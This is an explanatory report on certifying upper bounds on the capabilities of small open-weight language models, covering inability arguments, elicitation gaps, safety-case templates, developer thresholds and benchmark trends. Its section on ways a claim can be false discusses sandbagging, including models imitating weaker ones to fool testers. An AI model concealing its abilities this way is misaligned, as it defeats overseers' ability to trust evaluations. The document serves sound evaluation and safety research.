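# Certifying that small, widely distributed AI models are no more capable than claimed

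## What is being certified, and why an upper bound is the hard part

A language model is a computer program that writes text or code in response to text. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model has learned. A model's size is its number of parameters. A small model runs on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card, which in 2026 means it has up to roughly 35 billion parameters. An edge-deployed model runs on the user's own device instead of the developer's servers. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and most people use them over the internet.

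Certifying a small model's limits means vouching, based on evidence, that it can do no better than a claimed level on a specific kind of task. An example of such an upper-bound claim is "This model cannot find an unknown flaw in a web server, even with tools and many tries." Small size used to make these claims easy to believe, but small models now score as well on general tests as frontier models did only months earlier, so someone has to check the claims.

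Many small models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and change them. Three kinds of change are very common. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits on a smaller device. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 35 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes; at 4 bits it takes up 17.5, which fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or computer code. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the changes that can damage a model's safety behaviour.

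### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition in which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Propensity is what the model tends to do, which can easily differ from what it can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains. Safeguards are what a developer adds to stop harmful use. Some change the model's propensities, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others sit outside the model, such as filters that scan its inputs and outputs.

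A certificate that a model has limited strength has to concern its capability, because anyone who holds the weights can remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues point out that such a person can easily switch off an external filter. Enough fine-tuning on enough data will also undo the safeguards of any model, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for that purpose. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do when someone else runs it. A model that lacks an ability will still lack it after every safeguard is removed, though a user may be able to train it in.

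Safety researchers call a structured case of this kind an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) states it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) compares it with three other arguments by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may give an assurance that the diamond is safe (deference). Anyone who has an open-weight model can remove its controls and retrain it to be less trustworthy. Of the four arguments, only inability still offers some assurance, and it can weaken because the model can become more capable after release.

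A test score alone does not separate capability from propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensities, such as aversion to risk or willingness to make claims beyond their knowledge, led to predictable differences in task performance. So a low score can come from a weak model or from a strong one whose propensities hurt its performance. *Position* (2025) argues that most evaluations treat benchmark scores as measurements of capability without defining capability. This matters more for a certificate than for a leaderboard, because the certificate's claim depends on a low score meaning low capability.

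### One success against a hundred failures

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a small model can find a security flaw in a short program. If the model points to the flaw and writes an input that crashes the program, the tester knows it can do this at least sometimes.

Now suppose the model fails a hundred times. The hundred transcripts may look the same whether the model lacks the ability or would have succeeded if the tester had let it run the program, given it more room to reason, or put the request differently.

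One success at a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, meaning a level of ability the model certainly has, as long as luck is not a serious explanation. A yes-or-no question doesn't meet that condition, because the model can guess the answer. One success also doesn't show that the model is reliable. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish lower bounds of this kind but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out the model's best performance.

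Their main example is about tools. In an early test on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tasks, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error in software). Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies it with tools and organises its work. With its weights unchanged, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several. A certifier who had approved the 5% figure in good faith would have badly underestimated what the model could do. GPT-4 Turbo is old and was never small, but this lesson doesn't depend on its age or size.

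Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what a more determined user could get from the same model. Ordinary benchmarking is poorly suited to closing this gap. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that large samples measure average performance, whereas an upper bound concerns the best case, which is what the system can do once someone has worked around incidental failures. These include refusals and broken infrastructure, which automatic scoring counts as failures even though they are unrelated to the ability under test.

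The usual explanation for the asymmetry is poor elicitation, a problem with how the tester handles the model. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a single-author preprint, Mahran (2026) adds an explanation based on what the tester can distinguish. Mahran describes each party by the inputs it can tell apart. If $P_A(s)$ is what agent $A$ perceives when it receives input $s$, then $A$ cannot distinguish $s$ from $s'$ whenever $P_A(s) = P_A(s')$, and it must give the same reply to both.

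- If the model draws every distinction that the tester draws, and some more, it can ignore the extra ones and answer as a coarser model would. It needs to know how the tester perceives things, but given that, the tester sees no trace of the surplus.
- If the model confuses two inputs that the tester separates, it has to answer both alike. A tester who tries both will catch it.

So a stronger model can pass for a weaker one, but thorough probing will expose a weaker model posing as a stronger one. Mahran concludes that testers can never show from behaviour alone that a model fails to tell inputs apart unless they assume it is cooperating. This result covers only telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. Mahran also assumes that the model can work out how to imitate a weaker one, and gives no estimate of how often small models conceal their abilities.

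Barnett and Thiergart hold that a failed attempt is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. That seems right when the model narrowly fails, but less convincing when it also fails at much easier versions of the same task. Clymer and colleagues rely on this wider kind of failure in *Safety Cases*. They want testers to grade a series of tasks by difficulty and show that the model fails well before the dangerous one, which leaves a margin of safety. Their example is GPT-2, an early and very weak language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe however it is prompted. Even then, they find it difficult to rule out that later improvements in scaffolding will make a weak system dangerous, so they want the margin to be large.

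They also set out what a full inability argument has to establish. A red team (testers who act as attackers) lists the ways someone could cause harm with the unrestricted model, then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the harmful plan either. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning on examples of how to do them, and there must be reason to think that such fine-tuning reliably brings out ability. The model must also stay incapable as people modify it during the period of use, and the red team must be about as good as real users at thinking up ways to cause harm. Only the model's failure on the proxy tasks is a test result, while the other conditions are assumptions about the tests, the testers and the future, and a certificate is no stronger than the weakest of them.

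### Who would want a certificate, and for what decision

A developer faces the question before publishing weights, because it cannot recall the copies afterwards. OpenAI faced it in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. (The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, is well above the range of small models, but the decision has the same form.) OpenAI's paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability threshold, and this result contributed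 to the decision to release gpt-oss. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safeguards, duties or a decision not to release apply.

This method is well ahead of common practice. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complained that no shared standard guides such releases, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. An outside certificate would give others something they could examine instead of having to take the developer's word.

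A regulator might use a certificate to decide which models to exempt from duties. The European Union's AI Act already leaves room for this. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and hence poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider may contest this presumption on the basis of what the model can do. The Commission must reject arguments that the provider has not sufficiently substantiated, according to the text of Article 52 that the law firm Hannes Snellman publishes. Shrinking a general-purpose model does not remove it from the Act, because its smaller variants also count as general-purpose models. The Act does not say what would count as sufficient proof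 that a capability is absent.

A company that installs an open-weight model takes on work that the provider would otherwise do. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's client note, reports that companies are adding these models because many everyday tasks do not need a frontier model and frontier fees keep rising. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) relays a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that such companies may have to supply their own safety and security controls. A firm that puts a small model on staff laptops to summarise documents will want to know whether an intruder on one of those laptops also gains a competent hacking assistant. A sound upper-bound claim that ruled this out would let the firm choose lighter controls.

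### Three ways the claim can be false

An honest tester may miss something, as in the GPT-4 Turbo case, and such mistakes are more likely to matter when a model's weights are open. Barnett and Thiergart think tests for misuse can work if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, for instance because only the testers can fine-tune the model. Once the weights are public, attackers can fine-tune it too, and they have no deadline. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated more generally that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

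The developer may have understated the model's capabilities. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has a motive to make its model look weak, and Mahran cites work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can make a model approximately imitate the capability profile of a weaker one. Performing below true ability on a test is called sandbagging. The term also covers cases where the model does this on its own, without the developer knowing. More of the same testing does not help much, because the model's answers are misleading.

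Users may have improved the model after the test. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a few examples, together with longer reasoning, can raise a model's capabilities significantly above those advertised. Users can also supply missing knowledge without changing the weights. The same paper describes work by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A certificate based on the model's ignorance would have been accurate about the weights but of little use for judging what the model could answer with such documents.

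There is no sharp line between an ability that testing missed and one added later. If a user fine-tunes a model for an afternoon and it then succeeds at a task it had failed, the training may have uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one. That difference matters for deciding who was at fault, but whether the claim about the model's limits was false depends on whether it covered an afternoon of fine-tuning. Most such claims don't specify this.

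The certifier therefore starts by writing a claim precise enough for a test to refute. Size and training compute can then serve as a quick first screen. Next, the certifier tries to bring out the most the model can do and searches for abilities that those attempts missed. The certifier can use statistics to turn the remaining failures into a bound on how often the model might still succeed. All of this applies to one set of weights, so the certifier also has to tie the result to the files that people actually run, and keep it valid after release as users modify those files and find better ways to use them.

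## Writing a claim that a test could refute

Nobody can certify the claim "this model is weak", because no test result would contradict it. Suppose a small model can write working attacks on old web servers. Its developer can reply that old web servers are easy targets, that the user was an expert, or that the user had retrained the model first. Any of these replies may be fair, because the claim doesn't specify the tasks, the user or the version of the model.

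A testable claim has to settle these points in advance:

- The family of tasks. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, since it runs from writing a scam email to breaking into a power station. A single exercise is too narrow, since users will try tasks that the tester never did. The claim needs a rule for deciding which tasks belong, so that other people can write fresh ones.
- The level of success. No number of failures can establish "cannot do this", but a tester can check a rate, such as "solves fewer than one task in twenty".
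- The user's resources, meaning money, skill, tools, number of attempts and further training. As the GPT-4 Turbo case showed, a claim that leaves out tools and attempts can be both true and false of the same weights.
- The exact model file. A model usually circulates in several quantised versions, and anyone can publish an altered copy under the same name.
- The period of validity. Users keep finding better prompts and tools, so a claim without an end date is a prediction about every future method.

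A score on a general index, whose meaning can change when the publisher revises the index, settles none of these.

### Where the thresholds come from

The claim also needs a reason for the capability limit it sets. That reason usually comes from developers' safety frameworks, because they specify the levels of ability at which a model needs more protection.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest and covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development,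 according to a company statement quoted in the press report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

These definitions describe effects on the world. Before a tester can measure a model against "existing pathways to severe harm", someone has to translate the phrase into tasks and scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, points out that the framework does not describe the capability tests in detail.

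OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then unreleased model. OpenAI didn't claim to have shown that Astra had the capability, but it considered the failure of the inability argument serious enough to announce. A certifier of small models should likewise refuse the certificate when the tests are inconclusive.

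Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, comes closer to a testable claim because it describes the user. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

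The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons and a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses it if the team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The baseline is what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Even so, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

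Developers also revise their thresholds. The update log for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that the company clarified its threshold for AI research in April 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in company policies, lists a more specific definition of CB-2 in version 3.3, from May. A certificate that refers to a framework should therefore name the version.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the second public draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. Instead of setting a level of ability, NIST asks developers to write threat profiles, which state who might misuse the model, for which tasks, in what way, and how harm would result. Developers then estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to what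 attackers can already do with existing tools.

Two of NIST's recommendations apply to any upper-bound claim. When interpreting test results, the developer should allow for any attackers who could put more effort or money into the model than the testers did. The developer should also consider leaving a safety margin, with a larger one where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. NIST's guidelines cover models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which includes the larger of the small models but excludes most that run on phones.

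### From a threshold to a test result

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped write, shows how to get from a broad statement about risk to a particular test score. It sets the argument out so that others can see where they disagree, and it lists "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. The institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains that people implicitly make an inability argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

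Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide it into one claim about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and another about novel attacks.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the paper's example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The risk is that the AI system makes this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

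This step fails if the developer overlooks an easier route to harm. Some methods of attack are secret for national security reasons, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with government agencies. Tasks that are easy for people may also be hard for language models, or the reverse, so the easiest attack for a person may not be the easiest for a model. A model's failure at a simple attack is therefore weaker evidence that it would fail at harder ones than a person's failure would be.

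Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the template relies on developers watching for them after release, revising the safety case when they appear, and taking the system offline in an emergency. Developers cannot take a model offline once people have downloaded it, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may not catch harm from copies in time. They conclude that such a model may need more foresight at the start. A certificate for a small open-weight model would be better if it covered only known kinds of attack and stated this limit.

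Next, the developer turns each risk model into proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, with one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. The tasks for finding flaws range from locating a known flaw, given a short description, to discovering complex new ones that existing tools miss. To set the pass mark, the evaluators estimate, ideally by running an experiment, how well people at each skill level would do with only internet search.

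The proxy tasks can mislead in several ways:

- They may not resemble real attacks closely enough. NIST's draft asks red teams to use proxy tasks that are at least as easy as the real harm, because only then does failing the proxy imply failing the real thing.
- Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model happens to do badly.
- Skills may reinforce each other, so that separate scores understate what the model can do when it combines them.
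- Volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as real attackers. If the people who set the pass mark make little effort, the mark comes out too low and the certificate is harder to earn. If the people testing the model's help make little effort, the model looks less useful than it is.

The developer then chooses an evaluation setting. The model can work alone as an agent, using software that lets it act step by step with tools, it can work as an agent with occasional hints from a person, or people can attempt the tasks with its help in a human uplift experiment. People who run a model on their own machines can build an agent, which may be more capable than the same person working with the model directly, and they can give it hints when it gets stuck. Testing only through a chat window or only with an unaided agent would miss some of these uses, so a certifier has to test the model both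 with and without human help or limit the claim to one setting.

Finally, the developer reports a result, such as "the system did not score above the apprentice level on the flaw-finding tasks". Mistakes in running or scoring the test, poor elicitation or sandbagging could make this wrong. The objection that evaluations never give upper bounds applies here. Goemans and colleagues match the elicitation effort to the attacker in the risk model. Modest effort may be enough for a novice, but for a sophisticated attacker the testers should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. Some attackers will still have better private data or keep their best methods secret. Goemans and colleagues therefore set the threshold conservatively, so that a somewhat better attacker would still not get dangerous capabilities from the model.

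### How much confidence the argument can support

The UK AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks confidence should fall as results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, the argument depends much more on whether the tasks were realistic and the threshold was set in the right place. This supports certifying small models, provided the models fail the tasks by a wide margin.

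Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put numbers on a small fragment of the template. The fragment has seven components, and the conclusion holds only if all seven do. If the doubts about them are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven confidences. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a reader would have to be about 99.3% sure of each component:

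$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

With 95% confidence in each component, overall confidence would be about 70%. Barrett and colleagues suspect that such high confidence is very hard to reach for components that depend on judgements about the future, and even harder for a full safety case. They add that confidence might be higher if several separate arguments supported the same claim.

Barrett and colleagues also describe a trade-off between the strength of a claim and how confidently a developer can make it. The claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all is harder to support than the claim that the probability of a given amount of harm is below some figure. The same trade-off applies to a capability certificate, where "solves fewer than 5% of these tasks" is easier to defend than "solves none".

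Specialists in conventional safety engineering have been more critical. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template offers evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting the two. They are right, because a plan to monitor for new attacks shows that the developer hopes to notice them but doesn't show that the system poses no such risk.

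A broader complaint about safety cases for AI is that they treat a system as safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and testing was only one step. For a small model, the comparable evidence would include what the developer put into the training data and what it left out. A certifier who receives only the finished weights can't check this and has to rely much more heavily on tests.

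Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards, because they see a safety case as something to revise throughout a system's life. A certificate's claim does have to stay fixed, since a test can't refute a claim that the developer can reword after a bad result. But the certifier can keep revising the argument and evidence behind the claim.

### Absolute and marginal thresholds

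An absolute threshold is a fixed level of ability. A marginal threshold compares the model with what people can already get, as in "no stronger than what is already downloadable".

Supporters of marginal thresholds argue that withholding a model prevents very little harm if attackers can already download a stronger one for free. NIST's draft takes this approach, which industry groups had asked for. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, pointed NIST to a government report on open-weight models that recommends a marginal risk framework. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, urged NIST to follow the same report.

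A marginal claim can also be easier to test. The certifier runs the new model and an existing one on the same tasks with the same tools. The certifier needs only a lower bound on the existing model's capability, which its successes can provide. The certifier still needs an upper bound for the new model, but weak elicitation may hold back both models about equally and leave the comparison roughly right. It won't hold them back equally if the new model gains more from good tools or fine-tuning than the existing one does.

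The main advantage of an absolute threshold is that it shows what the model can do. If existing models are already good at breaking into hospital computer systems, a hospital preparing its defences learns little from hearing that a new model is no stronger. But an absolute threshold can go out of date. Once an ability is available everywhere, withholding another model that has it may deprive users of its benefits without protecting anyone.

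Anthropic's policy uses both kinds of reasoning. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment from the current version, reasoning that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to analyse absolute risk and to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if those models add little to the total risk. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, approval from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy is enough.

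Marginal thresholds drift upward with successive releases. Suppose the strongest downloadable model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and the rule allows a new release to score up to 2 percentage points higher. If the next model solves 12%, it becomes the new point of comparison, and the one after that may solve 14%. After ten such releases, the strongest model solves 30% of the tasks, even though all ten certificates were true when issued.

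A stricter rule that allowed no improvement would slow the drift but not stop it. Tests are too imprecise to detect very small improvements, and developers who never seek a certificate can raise the permitted level for everyone else. If one of them publishes a model that solves 20% of the tasks, every other developer can certify a model at 20%. Frontier developers face the same pressure. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system.

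A certifier can prevent drift by naming one reference model in the claim, in one particular file, that later releases do not replace. In practice this is an absolute threshold set by an old model's capabilities. Anthropic does something similar in CB-2 when it compares what a team can do with what it could have done using the AI models of 2023. Someone may still move the reference point later, but they have to do it openly.

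An absolute claim is the better basis for a certificate, because its meaning doesn't depend on what other developers release. Whoever decides whether to release the model can assess its marginal risk separately.

### An example claim

Imagine a developer that wants to publish the weights of Model M, which has 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a consumer graphics card. The developer wants a certificate that Model M cannot do the work of a cybersecurity practitioner, whom Goemans and colleagues define as someone with three to ten years of professional experience and a technical specialism. The claim could read:

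> Model M has a less than 5% chance of solving a randomly chosen practitioner-level cyber task at least once in ten attempts. This holds for any user with up to three years' experience in cybersecurity who spends no more than four weeks and $1,000 in total. The user may give the model a command line, web search and public security tools, and may fine-tune it on public data or on examples bought from a commercial AI model. No person or other AI model may help during an attempt. The claim covers the developer's 16-bit and 4-bit files, identified by their hashes, and any version that such a user can make from them. It is valid for six months after the last day of testing.

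A practitioner-level task here means finding or exploiting a software flaw on an isolated practice system. At least half of a panel of practitioners must have succeeded at the task within eight hours. The certifier writes new tasks that meet this definition and keeps them secret until the test, so that nobody can train the model on them. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one of the model's weights changes the hash.

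Practitioners solve these tasks at least half the time, so a limit of 5% leaves a wide margin. The certifier also requires the results to support this limit with 95% confidence. That confidence level accounts only for chance in which tasks the certifier drew and how the attempts turned out, not for doubts about whether the tasks resemble real attacks or whether the testers brought out the model's full ability.

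The claim allows for occasional successes, so one solved task would not refute it. But if Model M solved 20 out of 100 new tasks for someone who stayed within the limits, the claim would almost certainly be false, and the developer could not object that the user was too skilled or had retrained the model.

The claim does not cover some real dangers. An apprentice who works with the model and corrects its mistakes might achieve more than the model alone, and only a human uplift experiment could measure this. The claim's limits on skill and money are those of the apprentice in the template, so it also excludes a criminal group with experts and $100,000 to spend on fine-tuning.

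## What model size and training compute can and cannot rule out

A certifier can read a model's number of parameters from its files in seconds, and the developer can usually estimate how much computation the training took. If Model M's 27 billion parameters were too few for practitioner-level hacking, its certifier could rule out that capability without testing for it and save weeks of work.

A small parameter count does not show that a model is weak, though a few years ago it might have been a sensible shortcut. Google's Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024, scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The benchmark consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing would score about 25%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, has the same number of parameters and scores 90.5%, according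 to *Qwen3.8 27B*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Gemma 2's lower score was therefore not due to a shortage of parameters.

### How close small models have come

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. In April 2026, its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at its low setting. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier. Both small models can run on a MacBook when quantised. They were still well behind the best models of that month, which scored 57.

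Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind two far larger models: GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 58, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

Artificial Analysis now gives Qwen3.8 27B a score of 20. The weights are the same, but the company has replaced most of the tests.

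| When | Index version | Small models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 4.0 | Qwen3.5 27B: 42; Gemma 4 31B: 39 | GPT-5 (medium): 42; highest score: 57 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Qwen3.8 27B: 52 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 52; highest score: 63 |
| November 2026 | 5.0.2 | Qwen3.8 27B: 20 | Median open-weight model with 4 to 40 billion parameters: 11 |

The April scores predate version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June and which gave more weight to agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 on 6 August with an update to the software that grades answers, and Qwen3.8 27B came out eight days later. A blog post by Qubrid, an AI vendor, confirms that the score of 52 is on version 4.1.1. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because it no longer distinguished the best models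 from one another. Version 5.0 was in use by 1 November, when Raschka added its scores to an online gallery of models. Another copy of Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* shows that the score of 20 is on version 5.0.2.

Scores are therefore comparable only within a row of the table. On version 4.1.1, Qwen3.8 27B was 11 points behind the leader. On version 5, it is 16 points behind Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which Artificial Analysis put at 36 in November. Neither of those models leads the index, so Qwen3.8 27B is more than 16 points behind the leader.

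Artificial Analysis published the weight of each test in version 5.0.1, so the score of 20 can be broken down by test. Applying those weights to the model's results gives 20.0. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, contributes 6.7 points, while the three tests of terminal work and research physics contribute only 1.0 combined. Another 3.6 points come from holding back instead of guessing when the model doesn't know a fact. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would get all 5 points available there, so those points reflect a propensity to hold back.

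Epoch AI avoids the problem of changing scales by measuring the gap in time. Using data up to August 2025, it found that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models' scores 6 to 12 months later. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% seven months later.

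More recent figures are similar. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, released in February 2026, scores 145. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scores 147, and the margins of error overlap. For open-weight models of any size, the average lag since January 2026 has been four months.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, may be an example in Epoch's data. It scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, ahead of the 54% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored in June. But on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Phi-4 was behind even the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Votes also depend on style, so this doesn't prove that Microsoft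 trained Phi-4 for GPQA Diamond. An inflated benchmark score is the safer kind of error for a certifier, because it makes a model look more capable than it is and prompts more testing.

### Good at reasoning, poor at recall

A model's general score also doesn't show how much its abilities vary by task. In April, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 (medium) on agentic tasks by 55 to 46. Gemma 4 31B beat GPT-5 (low) by 36% to 27% on a set of hard command-line tasks, and by 23% to 18% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

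On factual recall, though, the small models did much worse than GPT-5. AA-Omniscience scores are the percentage of factual questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so a score below zero means more wrong answers than right. Both versions of GPT-5 scored -10, while Qwen3.5 27B scored -42 and Gemma 4 31B scored -45. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored -30. Artificial Analysis attributes the pattern to size and says that more reasoning alone cannot close the gap.

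That score also mixes knowledge with caution. Qwen3.8 27B answers 17.3% of the questions on a newer version of the test correctly and avoids a wrong answer on 71% of the rest. It gets about 24% of all the questions wrong, so its score is about -6. This is slightly better than GPT-5's -10, but the difference may only mean that the newer model guesses less. For a certifier, the 17.3% is a better measure of what the model has memorised.

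A test's difficulty matters at least as much as its subject. Qwen3.8 27B passes 79.8% of tasks on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, but 5.6% on version 4.0. Someone who saw only the second result might certify the model as harmless, even though the first result alone would make it look excellent at this work.

The model scores 0.5% on a scientific version of the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 70 tasks three times, so this is one success in 210 attempts. A certifier could reasonably say that the model rarely succeeds at such tasks, but the claim that it cannot do them would be false unless that one success was a grading error.

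### What a file can hold

A model's file size puts a firm limit on how much information it can store. A file of $n$ bits can be in at most $2^n$ different states. Suppose someone draws a table of $m$ random bits, and a model must reproduce it from memory, using a fixed prompt and fixed software. There are $2^m$ possible tables, and each state of the file can yield only one of them. If $m$ is larger than $n$, files of this size can reproduce at most a fraction $2^{n-m}$ of the possible tables. When the table is 100 bits longer than the file, this fraction is below one in $10^{30}$. Unlike a bound based on failed tests, this limit does not depend on how hard anyone tries to extract the table.

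Trained models store much less information than their 16-bit files could hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They chose the birthdays, universities and employers at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information each model had learned. Models of different sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Quantising a trained model to 8 bits per weight did not change the amount stored, but quantising it to 4 bits reduced the amount to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

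In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences with no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised this only slightly, which suggests that most of the extra space in the larger file goes unused.

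The two estimates differ partly because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model had to learn from sentences, while Morris and colleagues counted raw data. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters can hold 8 billion bits, or 1 gigabyte.

| Model size | 16-bit file | 4-bit file | Knowledge at 2 bits per parameter | Raw data at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 8 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB | 1.8 GB |
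| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 6.8 GB | 12.2 GB |

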